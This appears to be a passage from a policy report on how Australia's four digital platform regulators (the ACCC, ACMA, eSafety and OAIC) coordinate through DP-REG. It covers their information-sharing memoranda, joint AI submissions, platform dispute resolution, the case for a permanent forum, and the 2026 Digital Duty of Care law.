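Age assurance was the most pressing reason for the regulators to cooperate. New age-check duties under eSafety's registered codes began on 9 March 2026. By then, the OAIC had seen significant growth in age checks, according to its *Privacy Commissioner publishes new guidance to ensure proportionate age assurance*. In the joint announcement on the OAIC's website, eSafety Commissioner Julie Inman Grant said her agency had known "from the outset" that the social media minimum age would have to respect privacy.

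The agreement itself is much broader than age checks. In OAIC's *MOU between the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner and the eSafety Commissioner*, the two agencies cover their powers and functions generally. It is not binding either, but it is more specific than the four-way memorandum in several respects:

| | eSafety and OAIC | All four members |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Serious or systemic breaches, and matters that the law requires one agency to refer to the other | Sharing that fits the forum's strategic priorities |
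| Complaints | Agencies transfer cases where appropriate and consider asking for the complainant's consent | No specific process |
| Legal basis for sharing | The supplier must identify the provision it relies on | The supplier states the basis "if relevant" |
| Review | Every year, with a meeting of the two heads | Optional, from time to time |
| Unresolved disputes | Go to the two heads | Go to the steering committee |
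| Withdrawal | 30 days' notice | 14 days' notice |

The two agencies also promise to try to consult each other before publishing policy guidance. A company designing an age check could benefit, because it needs advice that works under both regimes. The four-way memorandum is looser, probably because it has to suit four agencies whose work overlaps to different degrees. The members can also choose which agreement to use when both apply. Each agency assigns the liaison role to the same post under both agreements, which should make the choice easier.

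### Does a non-binding memorandum change anything?

The memorandum arguably changes very little. The members could already talk to each other, and most pairs of members already had some legal authority to share information. The memorandum sets no deadline for answering a request and no penalty for ignoring one. Members can refuse without giving a reason and do not have to publish how many requests they make or refuse.

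In their joint statement, the members gave two main reasons for signing the memorandum. The first, as worded in the OAIC's copy, was "a more structured approach to cooperation" that would allow better coordinated responses to new risks. The second was that coordinated regulation could reduce compliance costs for businesses. The members did not estimate the savings or give an example of a problem caused by the lack of a memorandum.

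The case for a formal structure is still reasonable. The Commonwealth Ombudsman observed in 2009 that regulators that take companies to court tend to protect their evidence first and look for chances to share it second. An official who could commit a crime by disclosing the wrong document has good reason to refuse a request when the procedure is unclear. Agreed contacts and handling rules make requests easier to approve. The benefit is probably greatest for eSafety and the ACMA, which seem to have had no written agreement with each other before.

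The memorandum can help when caution or confusion keeps regulators from sharing information, but not when the law is the obstacle, as it is between eSafety and the ACCC, or when a regulator prefers not to share.

Evidence of the four-way memorandum's effect will be hard to find, because regulators usually keep exchanges about investigations confidential. One public sign of cooperation since June 2026 involves only two members. In July, the eSafety Commissioner's *Submission on draft Children’s Online Privacy Code* (2026) focused on how eSafety and the OAIC could carry out their overlapping schemes together, including by sharing "regulatory insights". But the two agencies already had their own agreement by then, so the submission is not evidence that the memorandum made a difference.

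## The forum's place in Australian digital policy

Ministers, departments and Parliament decide what Australian law requires of digital platforms, and the forum's four members enforce much of it. The forum advises the policymakers, mostly through joint submissions, and helps its members coordinate how they apply existing laws.

### Who makes policy and who enforces it

Four departments lead on the subjects that matter most to the forum:

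| Policy area | Lead department | Members that enforce the law |
|---|---|---|
| Competition, consumer protection, scams | Treasury | ACCC, with the ACMA expected to cover telecommunications companies on scams |
| Online safety, media | Infrastructure, Transport, Regional Development, Communications, Sport and the Arts | eSafety and ACMA |
| Privacy | Attorney-General's | OAIC |
| AI | Industry, Science and Resources | All four, each under its own laws |

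Policymaking is therefore about as divided as enforcement. In the final report of its five-year *Digital platform services inquiry* (2025), the ACCC called for new rules to stop large platforms from using their hold on data to keep rivals out, "where privacy impacts can be managed". Treasury would design such rules, but another department is responsible for privacy. The forum's members can point out the conflict to both departments but cannot settle it.

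Individual members also advise ministers directly, and the law sometimes gives them a stronger position than the forum, whose advice nobody has to seek. The Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), a draft released for consultation that September, would have required the minister to seek eSafety's advice before adding new categories of harmful material.

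### Joint submissions and working papers

In a statement of June 2025, DP-REG listed five joint submissions to government and parliamentary inquiries:

| Published | Recipient | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2023 | Senate Economics References Committee | Influence of international digital platforms |
| 26 July 2023 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Safe and responsible AI |
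| 9 May 2024 | Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence | Adoption of AI (a joint letter) |
| 5 July 2024 | Joint Select Committee on Social Media and Australian Society | Effects of social media |
| 4 October 2024 | Australian Government | Mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings |

Three of the five were about AI. None of the four members is Australia's AI regulator, but all of them deal with AI when it causes harm in their own fields. Without a joint view, a department writing AI policy would have to piece together four separate ones.

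The members have also published four working papers:

- **Algorithms (June 2023).** The members summarised research on the harms and risks of common types of algorithm, including those that moderate content and recommend it to users.
- **Large language models (October 2023).** This paper covered the benefits and risks of the models behind AI chatbots, and how the technology fell within each member's remit.
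- **Multimodal foundation models (August 2024).** The members did the same for AI models that work with several kinds of material, such as text, images and sound.
- **Immersive technologies (September 2025).** The members considered how technologies such as virtual reality could affect media, privacy, online safety, consumers and competition.

The third paper was used most directly in policy. The government was proposing compulsory safety requirements, or "guardrails", for AI in high-risk settings, and DP-REG says the paper informed the submission its members made on the proposal about six weeks later. But in its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government set mandatory guardrails aside and chose to rely mainly on existing laws. That leaves more of the regulation of AI to existing regulators, including DP-REG's four members, which strengthens the case for coordinating them.

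The ACCC also used the papers on AI and algorithms when it examined how generative AI might affect competition in related markets. In their 2025 statement, the members noted that the ACCC had also used an ACMA survey from September 2020 and an eSafety report on teenagers from February 2021 in its study of app stores. Both are older than the forum, so they don't show that the regulators needed it to use each other's research.

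DP-REG seems to be making joint submissions less often. In March 2026 its publications page listed none after July 2024, though the page omits the guardrails submission of October 2024.

### Dispute resolution, from 2019 to 2026

Advice from the forum's members can be slow to become policy, as with their work on complaints against platforms. In its 2019 inquiry report, the ACCC recommended minimum standards for platforms' internal handling of complaints, and an independent ombuds scheme for disputes that platforms fail to resolve. The scheme would have been open to consumers and small businesses.

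The ACCC repeated the idea in 2022 and asked for the internal standards to be mandatory. It wanted complaints processes that were accessible, timely and transparent, and that let users reach a person. The *Government's response to the ACCC Digital Platform Service's Inquiry* supported the 2022 recommendations in principle. As a first step, the government asked the industry to write voluntary standards by July 2024, while Treasury worked on further requirements. In 2025 the ACCC was still asking for mandatory standards and an external scheme, and said that many consumers and small businesses gave up on enforcing their rights.

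In its 2026 work program, DP-REG cited a report by the Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman, which handles complaints about phone and internet companies, on a growing gap in protection for platform users. The members planned to find out which disputes would fall outside the Scams Prevention Framework and other existing schemes, then work with government, industry and civil society on ways to cover them.

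If a platform's automated system wrongly suspends a florist's business page, she may lose substantial income. A scheme for scam victims would not help her, because nobody has scammed her. If the platform ignores her complaint, there may be no outside body that can order it to review the suspension.

The members' joint statement of 7 May 2026 focused on consumer and small business disputes outside the existing schemes, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Platform Regulators Forum issued joint statement on internal dispute resolution standards* (2026). The promised paper on the subject had not appeared by early December.

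Under the September draft of the duty of care bill, eSafety could require chosen classes of online service to have complaint and dispute processes, and set requirements for those processes. Companies that failed to comply would face a civil penalty. The communications minister, Anika Wells, said the final law would also introduce external dispute resolution pathways, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026).

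eSafety may therefore end up imposing some of what the ACCC first recommended in 2019. That would be progress for users, but it could also give a platform one complaints regime for scams and another under online safety law, with any standards from Treasury on top. The forum's paper could still be valuable if it worked out which complaints belong where. It would be more valuable before eSafety writes its requirements than after.

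### The proposal for a permanent forum

DP-REG continues from year to year only because its four member agencies choose to maintain and fund it. The ACCC used the term "permanent forum" to mean one with the government's endorsement and enough resources to do its work. The proposal would not make DP-REG a regulator or give it powers over companies.

The ACCC recommended that the government prioritise a whole-of-government approach to platform regulation and endorse DP-REG as permanent, according to the summary on its page for the *March 2025 final report* (2025). This was the final report of the Digital Platform Services Inquiry, which the ACCC released on 23 June 2025. The law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2025) gives a fuller version of the recommendation, in which the forum should have "adequate resources" for information sharing and collaboration, with no amount specified.

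The ACCC's survey on generative AI helps explain why it wanted a joint approach. In late 2024 it surveyed Australians aged 14 and over, and 96% had at least one concern. Misuse by scammers and the privacy of their information each worried 65%, and harmful or fake content worried 59%. A single AI product could raise all three problems, but scams fall mainly to the ACCC, privacy to the OAIC, and much harmful content to eSafety.

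In the same report, the ACCC also recommended that it keep monitoring new technologies under a proposed competition regime for digital platforms, with compulsory powers to gather information. It expected other parts of government to monitor the same technologies for their effects on privacy and security. Without some coordination, an AI company could receive similar questions from several agencies.

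The four members backed making the forum permanent in a joint statement on 27 June 2025, four days after the ACCC released its report. They argued that permanence would help them monitor issues that cut across their remits, do joint research without duplication, and regulate more cohesively. These are good aims, but the forum was already pursuing all of them. The members did not say which projects they had been unable to do without permanent status, or how much money they needed.

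Resources are the stronger argument. The OAIC had a backlog when the forum began, and forum business takes staff time away from each member's own cases. The forum has lasted more than four years on this basis, through a change of government and the departure of some of its founding heads, so it does not look close to collapse. The more likely danger is that joint work slips whenever the members are busy, which could plausibly explain the missing dispute resolution paper.

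The government's published response to the inquiry, dated December 2023, covers the 2022 recommendations but not the later proposal. In their 2026 work program, the members still described DP-REG as an "information-sharing and collaboration initiative" and mentioned neither government endorsement nor new funding.

The law firm Johnson Winter Slattery called the recommendation "critical" because the government's planned laws were likely to overlap. It said coordination should arguably extend beyond sharing information to the guidance that regulators issue. This is close to what regulated companies need, since they can manage four regulators that communicate little if the regulators' instructions are compatible.

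The regulators would find it harder to give consistent guidance than to share information, because each has to interpret its own Act and a court may later disagree with its interpretation. But they could, without a change in the law, commit to consulting each other before publishing guidance, as eSafety and the OAIC have already done in their bilateral agreement.

The IMAA, which represents independent media agencies, also supported the forum and backed a call to "continue and expand" it, according to Mediaweek's *IMAA backs ACCC push for digital platform reforms*. Expansion could mean more members, more staff or a wider range of subjects. The ACCC's recommendation covers only more staff, and only if the government pays for them.

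### What the British forum adds

Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum is a practical model for a permanent forum. It has a chief executive and a core team, whereas DP-REG's members supply its chair and secretariat. A dedicated team can continue work on a project when the member agencies are busy with their own cases.

DP-REG cannot make its members agree. Rijo (2026) writes in *DRCF* that the British forum has "no power to break a deadlock", and a better-funded Australian forum would probably have the same limit. More staff could produce the dispute resolution paper on time, but they could not decide whether a safety measure intrudes too far on privacy.

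In their 2025 statement, the members argued that permanent status would keep Australia in line with international approaches, and gave the British forum as their example. The argument is fairly weak on its own, since the existence of a similar body abroad does not show how well it works. It would be stronger if the members could cite conflicts that the British forum had helped to resolve.

The two forums also meet through the International Network for Digital Regulation Cooperation, alongside regulators from Canada, Ireland and the Netherlands. DP-REG's members use the network to share what they learn about platforms and promote consistent standards across borders. This could save effort because the same few companies operate in all five countries, though each country has its own laws.

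### What the new laws ask of the members

Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care legislation on 25 November 2026. The House of Representatives approved it by 97 votes to 43 and the Senate by 36 to 23, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). To win the Greens' support in the Senate, the government agreed to raise the maximum penalty from its proposed A$109 million to 5% of a company's global revenue. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election.

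The September draft required companies to do what was "reasonably practicable" to ensure a safe online environment. The test took account of the likely harm, the cost of preventing it, and whether a safety measure would damage privacy out of all proportion to the risk. eSafety would enforce the duty, so it would have to judge privacy questions, which are the OAIC's responsibility. If a messaging service scanned users' photographs for abuse material, eSafety could consider this a reasonable precaution while the OAIC considered it excessive collection of personal information.

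Privacy was still an issue when the bill reached Parliament. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's report *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), tabled on 20 November, has sections on privacy as a factor in the duty, the privacy and security of age checks, and the burden of risk assessments for companies. It also has a chapter on regulatory oversight and enforcement. The forum's members have reason to work together on all these questions.

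The draft contained several other changes that would affect the forum's work:

- **Industry codes.** The draft repealed eSafety's system of industry codes and standards for online content. Companies that designed their age checks around those codes would need new guidance, preferably from eSafety and the OAIC together.
- **Information sharing.** The draft amended the Online Safety Act's provisions on disclosing information. Depending on the final wording, this could narrow the gap that limits what eSafety may send to the ACCC.
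- **Coordination.** One of eSafety's listed functions was to coordinate the online safety activities of Commonwealth departments and agencies. So eSafety would have a legal mandate to coordinate on one subject, while the forum has none on any.
- **Timing.** The main duty would begin 12 months after the Act received royal assent, the formal step that turns a bill into law. If Parliament kept that timetable, the regulators have about a year to prepare.

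The deal with the Greens also gave social media users a right to sue companies, so judges may interpret the duty in cases that no regulator brought. The forum's members can agree on the order of their own investigations, but they cannot control when users sue.

eSafety will have to prepare for all this during a change of leadership. In October, McConvey (2026), in *Australia could make eSafety a committee to handle enforcement*, described Julie Inman Grant as the outgoing commissioner and reported that her office could become a committee. The forum's members would then have to decide who sits in eSafety's place among the heads.

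The Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025 requires banks, telecommunications companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect, report and respond to scams. The ACCC is expected to be the scheme's general regulator and already runs the National Anti-Scam Centre. A typical scam can begin with an advertisement, continue by phone and end with a bank transfer, so the regulators will often need to follow one case across all three industries.

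The government has proposed a single outside body, the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, to handle victims' disputes with platforms, phone companies and banks. People who have lost money would not have to work out which company was most to blame before choosing where to complain. The forum's members could not have created this arrangement by agreement, because making companies from three industries answer to one complaints body requires legal authority.
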